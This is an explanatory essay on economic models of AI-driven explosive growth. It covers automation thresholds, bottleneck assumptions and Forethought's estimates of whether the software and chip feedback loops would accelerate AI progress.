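The threshold for explosive growth looks surprisingly low in the paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about it. If AI does the same share of human tasks in every sector, long-run growth doubles at 8 percent and becomes explosive at 13 percent. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward the threshold as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods, because chip research has had much weaker diminishing returns than other fields.

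In the paper's best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. In practice, growth would accelerate until it hit a limit that the model leaves out.

The simulation starts with software research fully automated, which no company has achieved. METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before, but people there still do much of the important work. The simulation also leaves out bottlenecks because it uses a Cobb–Douglas formula, which sets the elasticity of substitution to one, as Greenblatt's formula for software progress does.

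This assumption matters most in fields where AI does little. The table shows how much faster research would go in a field where AI does 5 percent of the tasks and the amount of human work stays the same. The last column uses a harmonic mean, as in Benjamin Jones's model of research with θ = −1.

| Increase in AI labour | Speedup with Cobb–Douglas | Speedup with a harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.12 | 1.05 |
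| 1,000 times | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.05 |

In a laboratory science where AI does only a small share of the work, doubling the pace of research would take a million times as much AI labour, even without bottlenecks. With bottlenecks, no amount of AI labour could speed up the field by much more than 5 percent. Explosive growth in software could therefore leave such a science almost unchanged for a long time, unless AI took over more of the laboratory's work.

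### Three loops in AI development

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, the research organisation where Tom Davidson works, separately estimates the chance that AI progress would accelerate once AI does all the work of improving AI. The estimates leave out the effects of regulation and any deliberate slowdown.

| Feedback loop | What AI would do | Estimate of r | Chance that progress accelerates |
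|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, training and data | Around 1, with one estimate of 1.2 (range: 0.4 to 3.6) | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Do the research and design work of chip companies | About 4 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Build chips and factories with robots | Above 1 | About 80% |

Forethought adds the r values together when loops operate at the same time, as in the two-sector example. This raises the chance to about 75 percent for software and chip technology, and to about 90 percent for all three loops. But the loops aren't independent. If extra intelligence does little for research because other things hold research back, all three loops are weaker than they look.

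The software feedback loop is the least likely to accelerate, even though it needs no factory, because its returns diminish faster. Chip production is the most likely to, because twice as many robots can build about twice as many chips and robots, and any improvement in robot technology adds to that. But it also requires the most physical work, so it may be the slowest to start.

For chip technology, Forethought starts with an r of about 5 for all research inputs together and reduces it to 3, because human thinking makes up perhaps 60 percent of them. It then doubles that to 6, since better chips also allow more capable AI models, and lowers it to 4 because the easiest ideas run out. The step from 5 to 3 assumes that more thinking can partly make up for a lack of equipment and factory trials. If a new manufacturing process needs a trial that takes months, more thinking may not help at all,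 and the true figure would be lower.

### Why six years is so uncertain

A calculation for the software loop alone shows how much depends on r. The column by Davidson and colleagues cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality has fallen by about two thirds a year, which means that software efficiency triples. Suppose AI takes over all software research at that point, and computing power stays constant. If r is above one, software efficiency in this simple model becomes infinite after

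time in years = 1 / ((1 − 1/r) · ln 3)

This takes about five and a half years if r is 1.2, less than two years if r is 2, and 46 years if r is 1.02. It never happens if r is 0.8. The first figure is close to the six years in the simulation, but the simulation includes other sectors, so the match is partly a coincidence. Most of Forethought's range for r in software, 0.4 to 3.6, implies either an explosion within a few years or none at all.

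Davidson and colleagues likewise warn that an economy just above the threshold may take many decades to show explosive growth. Genewein and colleagues add that real-world limits usually bend such a curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity. Nobody knows at what point the curve would bend for AI research.

### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Jones and Tonetti forecast much slower growth, mainly because the elasticity of substitution between tasks in their model is below one, so the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues also consider such bottlenecks important, but they show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about the pace of automation.

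Under the harmonic mean, a field's speedup with unlimited AI labour is capped at one divided by the share of tasks that people still do. If AI takes over half of the remaining tasks every year, that cap doubles every year. At the historical rate in American private business, which Jones and Tonetti estimate at about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year, the cap rises by only about 1.7 percent a year.

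The historical rate also raises a doubt about the 13 percent threshold. Businesses that automate 1.7 percent of their remaining tasks a year automate 13 percent in about eight years. By this estimate, they have done so several times since 1950 without explosive growth. One explanation is that bottlenecks make the true threshold higher. Another is that earlier machines did little research, while the threshold assumes that AI does 13 percent of the tasks in both research and production. The record is a good reason not to read 13 percent as a forecast, but AI may still differ from earlier machines.

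Automating more tasks in a laboratory science requires robots that can prepare samples, repair equipment and handle whatever goes wrong. In OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein experiment, robots doing the staff's work could have shortened the three-week rounds considerably, but not the 20-hour incubation.
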